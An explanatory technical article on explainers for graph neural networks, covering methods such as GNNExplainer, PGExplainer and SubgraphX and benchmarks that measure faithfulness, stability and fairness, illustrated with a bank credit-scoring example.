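# Faithfulness, stability and fairness of explanations for graph neural networks

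## What does a graph neural network explainer produce?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from data with a network structure, such as molecules made of bonded atoms or papers that cite one another. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's records describe her by a few dozen features and link her to other customers with similar credit applications. A GNN uses these features and links to classify her as a bad credit risk. She, the bank, or an auditor may want to know which information led to that classification. An explainer is a method that takes the GNN and this prediction and returns the parts of the input that supposedly mattered, which may be some of her features, some of her links, or both.

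Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, used a dataset of this kind: a graph of 1,000 customers of a German bank, with 27 features per customer and 22,242 links between customers with similar applications. Their GNN classified customers it had not trained on as good or bad risks with 70.43% accuracy. About three in ten of these predictions were therefore wrong. An explainer has to account for the wrong predictions too, because it explains the model's behavior rather than whether an applicant would really have repaid the loan.

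### Message passing

A graph consists of nodes (here, customers) and edges (the links between them). Each node has a list of numbers, called its features. A GNN updates these numbers in rounds, called layers. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each round into three steps. First, the model computes a message for every pair of linked nodes from their current numbers. It then combines all the messages arriving at each node, for instance by averaging them. Finally, it merges the combined message with the node's previous numbers to get the new ones. After the last round, a classifier turns each node's numbers into a probability for each class.

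An example with three customers shows how this works. Anna is linked to Ben, and Ben is linked to Clara, but Anna and Clara are not linked to each other. Each customer's only feature is their number of late payments. In each round, a customer's new value is their old value plus half the average of their neighbours' old values. This is a simplified version of GraphSAGE, the architecture used in the German credit model. A real GNN would learn the weights (here 1 and 0.5) from data, use different weights in each layer, and pass the result through a non-linear function.

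| Customer | Late payments | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Clara | 10 | 12 | 15.5 |

In round 1 Anna gets 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Ben has two neighbours, whose average is 6, so he gets 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. In round 2 Anna gets 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5.

If Clara had no late payments instead of ten, Anna's value after round 1 would still be 4, because Clara is two steps away and each round moves information by one step. After round 2, Anna's value would be 6.25 instead of 7.5, because Ben's value by then includes some of Clara's. In general, a model with L layers computes a node's prediction only from nodes at most L steps away, which form the node's L-hop neighbourhood. The part of the graph used to compute a node's prediction is called its computation graph. Ying and colleagues built their explainer on the observation that the computation graph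 contains all the information the GNN uses for that prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph.

That can still leave a large search. The German credit model has two message-passing layers, and its customers have at least 22 links each on average, so hundreds of people can be within two links of a customer.

### Masks, and what happens to them

An explainer produces a mask, which is a list of scores, one for each part of the input that the explainer evaluates. An edge mask scores the links, a node mask scores whole customers, and a feature mask scores entries such as savings or late payments. In the example, deleting the link between Anna and Ben cuts Anna's final value from 7.5 to 2, while deleting the link between Ben and Clara cuts it only to 6.5. A sensible edge mask for Anna's prediction should therefore score her link with Ben higher.

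One kind of mask can be turned into another, but the conversion loses information. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, convert edge masks into node masks by giving each node the average score of its edges. If the two links in the chain score 0.9 and 0.1, Ben gets 0.5. He would also get 0.5 if both links scored 0.5, so the node mask no longer shows which of his links mattered.

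Raw scores are awkward to use as an explanation because almost every feature and edge has some score, so researchers usually apply a cut-off. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju kept the top 25% of features or edges. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark, did the same. For an applicant with 40 links and 27 features, this cut-off gives a 1 to the ten highest-scoring links and a 0 to the other thirty, or keeps about seven of the features.

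A mask of zeros and ones can be applied to the graph before running the model again. The 2021 procedure sets the applicant's features that scored 0 to zero and removes the links that scored 0, but leaves the other customers' features unchanged. The same GNN, without retraining, then makes a second prediction from the masked graph. If it predicts "bad risk" from both the full and masked graphs, the selected parts were at least enough to produce the same prediction. Much of the testing of explainers starts from this comparison.

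The 25% cut-off is a convention, and it can distort the explanation. If a single link determined the applicant's result, the cut-off still keeps ten, including nine that didn't matter. If thirty links contributed about equally, it leaves out twenty of them. Ying and colleagues fixed the size of the explanation instead. On real data they limited the subgraph to a size of ten and the features to five. On artificial graphs they set the subgraph to the size of the pattern they had planted, which is information nobody has about a real loan decision.

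### How explainers arrive at their scores

Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained GNN. Agarwal and colleagues sort them into three families by whether the scores come from gradients, from perturbing the input, or from a simpler stand-in model.

Gradient-based explainers measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input. VanillaGrad, which was borrowed from image classification, computes the derivative of the GNN's output with respect to each of the applicant's features. In the three-customer example, Anna's final value is 1.125 times her own late payments, plus 1 times Ben's, plus 0.125 times Clara's, so the derivative for her own feature is 1.125. Real GNNs are not linear, so their derivatives depend on the input values. If late payments have already raised the probability of "bad risk" to 0.99, one more hardly changes it, and late payments get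 a score near zero even though they caused the prediction. Integrated Gradients addresses this saturation problem by averaging the derivative along a path from a neutral baseline, such as all features at zero, to the applicant's real values. It then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline, which gives 1.125 × 2 = 2.25 for Anna's late payments. Both methods can also score edges if the GNN accepts edge weights, but Ying and colleagues doubt that gradients suit graphs, because an edge either exists or doesn't and a derivative only describes the effect of a small change in its weight.

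Perturbation-based explainers change the input and record what happens to the output. Trying every combination is hopeless: 40 links have more than a trillion subsets. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, gets around this by letting links exist partially. It gives every edge in the computation graph an adjustable score, squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1, multiplies the edges by them, and runs the GNN on the faded graph. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to minimise

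−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M)),

where ŷ is the class the GNN originally predicted, A is the table of which nodes have links, M holds the scores, σ does the squeezing and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In words, the faded graph should make the original prediction as probable as possible. Extra penalties push the mask to be small and its scores to be close to 0 or 1, and at the end the method discards the low ones. A feature mask is learned alongside in much the same way. For the features it masks out, GNNExplainer substitutes values drawn from the data, because setting them to zero would miss features that matter precisely when they are near zero, like a spotless payment record.

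All of this must be repeated for every applicant. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to score edges for all applicants. For each edge, this network takes the numbers the GNN has computed for the two customers it connects and for the customer whose prediction is being explained. Its output determines how likely the edge is to belong to the explanation. During training, PGExplainer samples graphs according to these probabilities, passes them through the GNN, and adjusts the scoring network until the predictions match the original ones. Explaining a new applicant's prediction then requires no further training. PGExplainer scores only edges because Luo and colleagues considered feature explanations well covered by work outside graphs.

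Sharing one scoring network across graphs also helps avoid what Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) call hindsight bias. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* illustrates the problem with a model that decides whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. An explainer that optimises for one graph at a time can keep a single black edge and remove everything else, because the model still answers "more black". This explanation is misleading, since the model counted all the edges to reach its original answer. The paper's method, GraphMASK, trains a classifier over many graphs to decide, for each edge in each layer, whether the message along it can be dropped. The classifier uses only what the GNN has computed up to that layer, so it cannot work backwards from the final prediction. It is trained to drop as many messages as possible while keeping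 the output within a set tolerance. GraphMASK replaces each dropped message with a learned constant, because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may behave erratically when most of those neighbours are removed.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which works on groups of nodes because several links may matter together even when none matters much alone. It starts with the whole graph and removes nodes step by step, and the different orders of removal form the branches of a search tree. It produces a subgraph directly instead of assembling one from separately scored edges. The tree grows exponentially with the graph, so the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) considers the method unusable on large graphs.

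Surrogate-based explainers fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour around one node, without using the GNN's internals. GraphLIME takes the applicant and her neighbours and measures how similar these customers are to one another on each feature and in the GNN's outputs. It then searches for a small set of features whose similarities reproduce those in the outputs, with a penalty that drives most feature weights to exactly zero. If customers with similar savings get similar predictions, savings will score high. PGMExplainer randomly perturbs node features many times and records how the prediction changes. It drops the variables that seem to have no influence and fits a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which) to the rest. Unlike a list of scores, the diagram can show that one neighbour matters only in combination with another, but fitting it takes a lot of computation.

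For the same refused applicant, GraphLIME's explanation might consist of her savings and the length of the loan, and PGExplainer's might consist of ten other customers. The two explanations neither contradict nor confirm each other.

Self-explainable GNNs don't need a separate explainer. They first select a subgraph as the explanation and then predict from that subgraph. These networks have failures of their own, even though this design appears to guarantee that the prediction is based on the explanation.

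### What an explanation should get right

Every method above returns a mask, good or bad. Agarwal and colleagues judge masks on faithfulness, stability and fairness preservation. They took the first two criteria from earlier work and introduced the third for GNN explanations.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. Suppose the applicant's explanation highlights her low savings, but the GNN classified her by her links to a cluster of customers who had defaulted. If she saves for a year and applies again, she will get the same refusal, even though saving more is reasonable advice for someone who wants a loan.

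Stability means that the explanation stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not change. Suppose a clerk corrects the loan amount by a few euros. The prediction is still "bad risk", but the explanation switches from the customer's savings to her employment. The bank now has two different reasons on file for one decision and no good way to choose which to put in the letter. Stability alone is easy to achieve but not sufficient, since an explainer that returned the same seven features for every customer would be perfectly stable but useless.

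Fairness preservation requires explanations to match the model's treatment of different groups. If the GNN treats women worse than men, its explanations should show that, and if it doesn't, they should not suggest that it does. Suppose an auditor has to judge the bank's GNN from its explanations. If they list only loan amounts and payment histories while the model penalises women, the auditor clears a biased model. If they keep pointing to gender when the model hardly uses it, the bank may spend months on unnecessary repairs. The type of mask also matters, because an edge mask has no entry for gender. An auditor with only PGExplainer would therefore have to look for bias indirectly, for example by changing the recorded gender and checking whether the selected links change.

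## How can an explanation be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Nobody knows which links and features the bank's GNN really used to refuse the applicant, so an explanation of her refusal can't be judged right or wrong. Researchers first got around this by building graphs in which they had set the right answer themselves. A well-known example is BA-Shapes, a random graph with five-node "houses" attached to it, each a square with a triangle for a roof. The GNN has to identify which nodes belong to a house. If it classifies a node as part of a house, the reason is presumably the rest of the house, so the house serves as the ground-truth explanation and a good explainer should mark it. Agarwal and colleagues include a version of BA-Shapes in GraphXAI, the software library released with their 2022 benchmark.

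GraphXAI scores the match with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts that the mask and the ground truth share by the number of parts that appear in either:

accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the parts the explainer marked correctly, FP the parts it marked wrongly, and FN the parts it missed. In a neighbourhood of 20 nodes, five of which form a house, the usual 25% cut-off keeps five nodes. If three of them are in the house, the explainer has marked two wrong nodes and missed two right ones, so it scores 3 / (3 + 2 + 2) = 0.43. Five nodes picked at random would most often include one house node, which gives a score of 1/9, or 0.11.

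In a neighbourhood of 40 nodes, where the cut-off keeps ten, even a perfect ranking would score only 5/10.

### Why the planted answer can be wrong

All of this assumes that the GNN uses the pattern the dataset's makers planted. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) challenged that assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and later work has added examples that support their objections.

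A planted pattern often contains more evidence than the model needs. If triangles occur nowhere else in the graph, a GNN can recognise a five-node house by its roof alone. An explainer that correctly returns the three roof nodes then scores 3/5, while one that returns all five, including two the model did not use, scores 1. *DT+GNN* (2022) gives a real case with a GNN made of decision trees, whose reasoning a person can read directly. On a benchmark about finding cycles, this GNN checked for nodes with exactly two neighbours, which takes less evidence than the whole cycle.

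Sometimes a GNN uses no pattern for one of its answers. One GNN, trained to say whether a graph contained a house or a cycle, learned to recognise only houses and treated cycles as "not a house". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which summarises the objections of Faber and colleagues, calls this the bias-term problem, in which the GNN has a default answer and departs from it only when it finds evidence for the other one. An explainer that highlights the cycle would get full marks even though the GNN did not use the cycle to reach its answer.

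A GNN that predicts badly may not have learned the planted pattern. A low explanation accuracy score could then mean either that the explainer failed or that it correctly identified what the model used instead.

Real data has similar problems. Several earlier papers tested explainers on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and took the nitro group (NO₂) as the correct explanation. *DT+GNN* objects that every molecule in MUTAG has this group, so its presence can't separate the two classes. (That can only apply to the smaller of two collections that go by this name, which has about 200 molecules. GraphXAI draws on the larger one, where some molecules lack the group.)

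The strongest objection to planted-pattern benchmarks is that a method may recover the ground truth without looking at the GNN, in which case a high score doesn't show that an explanation reflects how the model works. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) tested such a method. The method takes the table of links, normalises it by each node's number of links, and multiplies it by itself, which gives a high value to nodes connected to the node in question by many short paths. Ranking nodes by this value scored 98.1% on one standard benchmark and 95.9% on another, because planted nodes differ from the rest of the graph in how many links they have.

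Faber and colleagues had built three new benchmarks to avoid these traps. On two of them, the same ranking, which ignores the GNN entirely, scored 93.0% and 99.6%. FastDnX, the explainer that *Distill n' Explain* introduced, fits a simpler model to the GNN and scored about the same, at 94.0% and 99.5%.

### Scores that need no answer key

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju responded by giving up on ground truth. In their study (posted in 2021, published in 2022), they made slightly altered copies of each test node by changing its features a little, rewiring a few of its links, or both. They then measured four things:

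- how much the GNN's predictions for the node and its copies change when it gets only what the mask keeps (unfaithfulness);
- how far the mask moves between the node and an altered copy (instability);
- how far the mask moves when only a sensitive attribute such as gender is flipped (counterfactual fairness mismatch);
- whether predictions from the masked graph show the same gap between two groups as the GNN's own predictions (group fairness mismatch).

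None of these requires knowing the right mask, so they work on the bank's data as well as on artificial graphs. Of the study's nine datasets, five are networks of academic papers, one is MUTAG, and three have sensitive attributes. Those three cover the German bank's customers, 18,876 defendants whom US courts released on bail, and 30,000 people whose credit card payments the GNN has to predict.

The seven explainers were VanillaGrad, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMASK, GraphLIME and PGMExplainer. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju added two baselines, one that scores features at random and one that scores the node's links at random. These baselines replace the known right answer as the point of comparison. An unfaithfulness score of 0.43 is hard to interpret alone, but if random links also score 0.43, the explainer did no better than chance on this measure. On most of the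 datasets, random links had the best faithfulness score of any method.

The four scores are correlated in pairs, so an explainer that does well on all of them has passed something closer to two separate tests than four. Across methods and datasets, unfaithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with group fairness mismatch, and instability had a correlation of 0.85 with counterfactual fairness mismatch. These correlations make sense because unfaithfulness and group fairness mismatch both compare predictions from the full and masked graphs, while the other two scores both compare one mask with another.

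### ShapeGGen: graphs made to order

In GraphXAI (posted in 2022, published in 2023), Agarwal and colleagues kept these scores but also tried to improve the reference answers against which explanations are checked. Their generator, ShapeGGen, builds graphs whose labels follow from a known rule.

ShapeGGen starts from a motif, a small shape such as a house or a triangle, and makes many copies of it (1,200 in the standard graph, SG-Base). It grows each copy into a cluster of about 11 nodes by attaching new nodes one at a time, mostly to nodes that already have many links. This gives a few nodes far more links than the rest, as in the German credit graph. ShapeGGen then connects the clusters, discarding any new link that would put a node within one step of more than two motifs. Nodes within one step of one motif are labelled class 0, and those within one step of two are class 1. SG-Base has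 13,150 nodes in total.

Each node in SG-Base has 11 features. Four help to predict the label because ShapeGGen draws their values around different centres for the two classes, and the rest are noise. A homophily setting adjusts the noise features so that linked nodes resemble each other or, with the sign reversed, differ from each other. A protected feature also stands in for gender or race. ShapeGGen first sets it equal to the node's label and then flips it with a chosen probability. SG-Base uses a probability of 0.5, so the protected feature carries no information about the label. A graph called SG-Unfair uses 0.75, which usually gives the feature the opposite value to the label, so a GNN can use it to predict the label.

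The generator also produces the ground truth, as separate masks for nodes, links and features. The node mask marks every motif node that the GNN can reach from the node being explained, the link mask marks the links among these motif nodes and between them and the explained node, and the feature mask marks the informative features.

Agarwal and colleagues state that ShapeGGen avoids redundant explanations, weak models and trivial answers, but their own description leaves some room for doubt. The label depends on motifs one step away, but the ground truth includes motifs up to three steps away because the GNN has three layers. A GNN that had learned the exact rule could ignore the distant motifs, and an explainer that correctly left them out would score lower. The informative features also predict the label, so a GNN could rely on them and make little use of the shapes. The study compares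 explainers only with random masks, which are easier to beat than the ranking by links that did so well on earlier benchmarks.

### How accurate were the explainers?

GraphXAI tests eight explainers: plain gradients (VanillaGrad), Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, PGMExplainer, and two more gradient methods from image classification, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation. Besides the ShapeGGen graphs, Agarwal and colleagues used molecules whose relevant parts are known from chemistry. Two of the molecule tasks come from *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020). In one, the GNN has to detect a benzene ring. In the other, it has to detect whether a molecule contains both fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen). For MUTAG, Agarwal and colleagues cut the collection from 4,337 molecules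 to the 1,768 whose labels match the presence or absence of certain toxic groups.

Many of these molecules have more than one correct explanation. In a molecule with two benzene rings, either ring is enough to make it positive, so GraphXAI compares the mask with each correct explanation and keeps the highest score. The table gives the resulting accuracy for node masks, where 1 is a perfect match.

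| Explainer | SG-Base | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradients | 0.193 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.085 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.036 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.042 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
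| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.008 |

SubgraphX was 145.95% more accurate than the other explainers, on average over the ShapeGGen graphs, but the other explainers did poorly. On SG-Base, three of the other seven did worse than random nodes, and SubgraphX itself scored only 0.324. If the mask and the ground truth are the same size, that score means they share just under half their nodes.

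SubgraphX also doesn't lead on every kind of graph. It was the most accurate explainer on benzene, but it was slightly worse than random on MUTAG and far worse than random on fluoride-carbonyl. It may have done so badly on fluoride-carbonyl because it looks for a connected piece of the graph, while the fluoride and the carbonyl group can be at opposite ends of a molecule, though Agarwal and colleagues don't test this possibility.

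Integrated Gradients had the lowest accuracy of any method on benzene, well below random, but the best faithfulness score. The GNN may detect benzene without using the whole ring, in which case the answer key is wrong. The faithfulness score may instead measure something other than faithfulness, and the benchmark provides no way to determine which is true.

### No explainer wins everywhere

Both studies conclude that no method does well on every property. The table lists the explainer with the best average score in each of four of their experiments, excluding the random baselines.

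| Data | Faithfulness | Stability | Counterfactual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card holders | GraphMASK | GraphMASK | GraphMASK | GraphMASK |
| Network of research papers | GraphLIME | GraphMASK | no sensitive attribute | no sensitive attribute |
| SG-Base, node masks | SubgraphX | PGExplainer | PGExplainer | GradCAM |
| SG-Base, link masks | PGExplainer | SubgraphX | SubgraphX | SubgraphX |

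GraphMASK is only an apparent counterexample. It won on all four properties in the first row, but on the network of research papers in the same study by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, its unfaithfulness was 0.586, the worst of all nine methods and worse than both random baselines. A bank that chose GraphMASK for its results on credit card data would have little reason to expect similar results on a different graph.

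The two SG-Base rows are perhaps more surprising, because SubgraphX and PGExplainer nearly swap positions even though the graph is the same and only the type of mask differs. GradCAM's lead on group fairness is too narrow to mean much, since Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were within 0.001 of it. The best explainer therefore depends on the data, the type of mask and the property that matters. An auditor looking for bias and a chemist looking for a toxic group could reasonably pick different methods.

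This doesn't show up in broad averages. Across all its node-classification datasets, the earlier study found that surrogate-based explainers did better on stability and counterfactual fairness, while perturbation-based ones did better on faithfulness and group fairness. But GraphMASK, the most stable explainer in each of the first two rows, is perturbation-based.

### What later benchmarks changed

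By 2022 there were enough ways of testing explainers that the tests needed classifying. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for testing explanations of node classification, tabulates how earlier papers evaluated their methods. It lists the study by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju among those that used the same mechanism as GraphFramEx under a different name. Two scores with different names may therefore measure the same thing, so readers have to check the formulas when they compare scores across papers.

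*BAGEL* (2022) separates four qualities: faithfulness, sparsity, correctness and plausibility. A faithfulness score needs a sparsity check on the explanation's size, because an explainer that returns the whole graph will always preserve the prediction. Correctness offers another way to test an explanation without knowing the right answer. Researchers inject a correlation into the data to change the model's decision, then check whether the explainer finds it. This addresses the main objection to planted patterns, because the researchers try to make the model depend on the pattern instead of assuming that it does. According to *BAGEL*, injecting a suitable correlation is not always straightforward.

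Plausibility measures how well explanations match the reasons people give. A low score is again ambiguous because either the explainer has failed or the GNN reaches its predictions differently from people, and *BAGEL* concludes that nobody can tell which.

### Known substructures in real molecules

The most thorough attempt so far at a trustworthy answer key is a molecular benchmark, *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025). It uses 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and sets seven yes-or-no tasks with explicit rules. Three of the tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. The fourth is to detect indole, a benzene ring fused to a smaller ring that contains nitrogen. The fifth is to detect any of the PAINS, a list of 480 patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether the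 molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

These tasks are easy by design. If an explainer can't find the boron atom in a molecule when the model detects boron almost perfectly, there is little point in trying it on toxicity. Proszewska and colleagues mostly report results for GIN, a common GNN architecture, which had a weighted F1 score above 92% on every task. Weighted F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

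They also checked whether the GNN used the intended atoms, which earlier benchmarks had mostly assumed. When they replaced the ground-truth atoms with carbon, the model's F1 score fell from 99.80 to 0 for boron and from 99.33 to 8.55 for indole, but only from 94.02 to 39.63 for PAINS. The model also recognised boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole almost perfectly in nonsense molecules made of randomly combined atoms.

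The indole result shows that the GNN needs the nitrogen, but not that it uses all nine atoms in the indole's rings. The other eight are already carbon, so the substitution removes only the nitrogen. An explainer that marked just the part the model relied on could therefore still lose points. Proszewska and colleagues say they can't fully guarantee that the model relies only on the intended substructure.

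The benchmark also introduces a test for molecules that lack the feature the GNN is trained to detect. When a GNN correctly answers "no boron", no atom deserves more credit than any other, so the explainer should score all atoms about equally. The benchmark gives the explanation 1 if no atom's score is an outlier and 0 otherwise. A score is an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third. The Jaccard index is unsuitable here because the ground truth is empty, so marking any atom gives a score of zero.

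When there is a pattern to find, the benchmark uses a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant atom gets a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Chance is 0.5. AUROC needs no cut-off, so the 25% rule can't distort it. Averaged over the seven tasks, the results for atoms were:

| Explainer | Finds the pattern (AUROC) | Marks nothing when there is no pattern |
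|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradients | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution (a gradient variant) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| FastDnX | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Gradient methods were best at locating a pattern, but most of them also singled out atoms in about half or more of the molecules that had none. A chemist might see the highlighted fragment in such a molecule and investigate it. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX rarely raised false alarms but were worse at finding real patterns. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would get a perfect 1 in the last column and 0.5 in the other, so Proszewska and colleagues advise against relying on the average of the two.

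The trade-off was more extreme for bonds. PGExplainer had the best AUROC, 0.72, but scored only 0.02 on molecules without a pattern, so it nearly always marked some bond. The same explainer can also give inconsistent results for atoms and bonds. When there was no pattern, Deconvolution usually marked no atoms (0.79), but its score for bonds was 0.38.

Mistakes by the GNN don't account for these failures. When Proszewska and colleagues kept only the molecules the GNN had classified correctly, explainers' scores for atoms changed by at most 0.06, with one exception. The ring tasks were the hardest for explainers, even though the GNN counted rings with an F1 above 99%. But all seven tasks classify whole molecules of up to about 60 atoms, so the results may not apply to classifying a single customer in a network like the bank's.

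## Do the explanations reflect what the model computes?

Suppose the bank's GNN gives the loan applicant a 90% probability of being a bad risk, and an explainer marks ten of her 40 links. When the GNN is given only those ten links, the probability falls to 60%. It still predicts "bad risk", but the ten links don't fully account for the original prediction. Researchers measure an explanation's unfaithfulness by the size of this change in the predicted probabilities.

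### Two formulas for the same change

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju use the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The applicant's probabilities change by −0.3 and +0.3, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. They repeat the comparison on slightly altered copies of the applicant, always with the mask made for the original, and take the average:

unfaithfulness = (1/|K|) Σ ‖f(G_u′) − f(t(E_u, G_u′))‖₂.

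K is the set containing the applicant u and her copies, |K| is the number of members, and the sum runs over every member u′. G_u′ is that member's computation graph, f is the GNN, E_u is the explanation for the original applicant, and t removes whatever E_u leaves out. If the distances are 0.42 for the applicant and 0.30 and 0.54 for two copies, the explanation scores (0.42 + 0.30 + 0.54) / 3 = 0.42. Including the copies tests whether the explanation also holds for people very similar to the applicant.

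A perfect score is 0. The worst is √2, about 1.41, which requires the GNN to switch from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another. With two classes, dividing the score by √2 gives the average change in probability. The formal definition calls an explanation faithful if its score is below an "infinitesimally small constant", but the study never gives that constant a value, so the score can be used to rank explainers but not to decide whether any of them is faithful.

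GraphXAI, the 2022 benchmark, uses a different formula:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(p‖q)).

p stands for the probabilities from the full graph and q for those from the masked graph. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the classes. For the applicant this gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226, so her explanation scores 1 − exp(−0.226) = 0.20. This formula uses no altered copies, and its values run from 0 to 1. If the GNN was certain of its original prediction, the score equals the drop in that class's probability, so a fall from 100% to 25% scores 0.75.

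The 0.42 and the 0.20 describe the same explanation, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable. The formulas can also rank explanations differently. If the applicant's probabilities had gone from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), the L2 distance would still be 0.42, but the GraphXAI score would be 0.27 instead of 0.20.

In that reversed case, the masked graph makes the GNN more confident in its original answer, but both formulas still count the change as unfaithful. This puts GNNExplainer at a disadvantage, because it searches for the mask that makes the original class as probable as possible. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that it does so whatever the original probability was. If the GNN gave a 60% probability that the applicant was a bad risk, GNNExplainer will select links that raise the probability to 90% over links that leave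 it at 60%.

### Random links are hard to beat

On the graph of 30,000 credit card holders, randomly chosen links had an unfaithfulness of 0.020 and GNNExplainer had 0.021. GraphMASK did better, at 0.012, and PGMExplainer did far worse, at 0.283. Keeping a random quarter of a person's links changed the GNN's predicted probability by about 1.4 percentage points on average. The change was 0.8 points with GraphMASK's explanations, about 0.6 points smaller than with random links, and 20 points with PGMExplainer's.

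Scores were much higher on ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 computer science papers that the GNN sorts into 40 subject categories. Random links (0.431) and GNNExplainer (0.430) again scored almost the same. GraphLIME had the best score, 0.260, and GraphMASK had the worst, 0.586.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju's tables don't support their claim that random links had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets. The table below compares random links with the best real explainer on each of the nine datasets.

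| Dataset | Random links | Best explainer | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bank customers | 0.049 | GraphMASK | 0.034 |
| Defendants on bail | 0.040 | GNNExplainer | 0.042 |
| Credit card holders | 0.020 | GraphMASK | 0.012 |
| Cora (research papers) | 0.004 | GraphLIME | 0.001 |
| PubMed (research papers) | 0.002 | GraphLIME | 0.001 |
| Citeseer (research papers) | 0.005 | GraphLIME | 0.001 |
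| ogbn-mag (research papers) | 0.002 | GraphLIME | 0.001 |
| ogbn-arxiv (research papers) | 0.431 | GraphLIME | 0.260 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.022 | Integrated Gradients | 0.086 |

Random links scored best on two of the nine datasets. Their lead on MUTAG is doubtful because the standard errors (0.029 for random links and 0.046 for Integrated Gradients) are large compared with the difference between the two scores. On four of the networks of research papers, most methods scored so close to zero that their ranking hardly matters.

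The results do support a weaker claim, that no explainer beats random links on average across the eight datasets where the GNN classifies nodes. Random links and GNNExplainer both average 0.069 (lower is better), and every other explainer does worse, from GraphLIME at 0.081 to Integrated Gradients at 0.149. But ogbn-arxiv accounts for more than three-quarters of the random links' total, so the average mostly reflects that one dataset.

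The comparison is also unfair to methods that explain predictions by features. A feature mask for the bank's applicant removes about 20 of her 27 features and leaves all her links, while a link mask removes 30 of her 40 links and leaves all her features. One mask may change the GNN's output much more than the other, even when the features and links are chosen at random. On the German data, random features scored 0.208 and random links 0.049.

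Feature explainers look better when compared with random features. GraphLIME beat random features on all eight node-classification datasets, often by a wide margin. Lower scores are better, and GraphLIME scored 0.038 against 0.098 for credit card holders and 0.260 against 0.529 on ogbn-arxiv. Plain gradients barely beat random features on ogbn-arxiv, at 0.528, and Integrated Gradients did worse than random features for credit card holders, at 0.147.

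The same reason cannot account for the weak results of the methods that select links. GraphMASK beat random links on two of the eight datasets, and PGExplainer beat them on only one, ogbn-arxiv, where it scored 0.338. GNNExplainer scored within 0.003 of random links on all eight.

### What a tie with chance means

GNNExplainer's scores are consistent with picking links at random, but a good explainer could also score no better than chance, depending on how the GNN uses the links.

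The GNN may hardly use the applicant's links. If it rejects her because of her savings, removing any 30 of her links barely changes the prediction, so every link mask gets a good score, including a random one.

Or the links may matter but be interchangeable. Suppose all 40 of the applicant's neighbours have defaulted and the GNN refuses her for that reason. Any ten of them would produce the same refusal, so an explainer that selects neighbours carefully can't do better than one that picks them at random. A letter that named ten particular customers as the reason would still mislead her, because the other thirty would also have led to a refusal.

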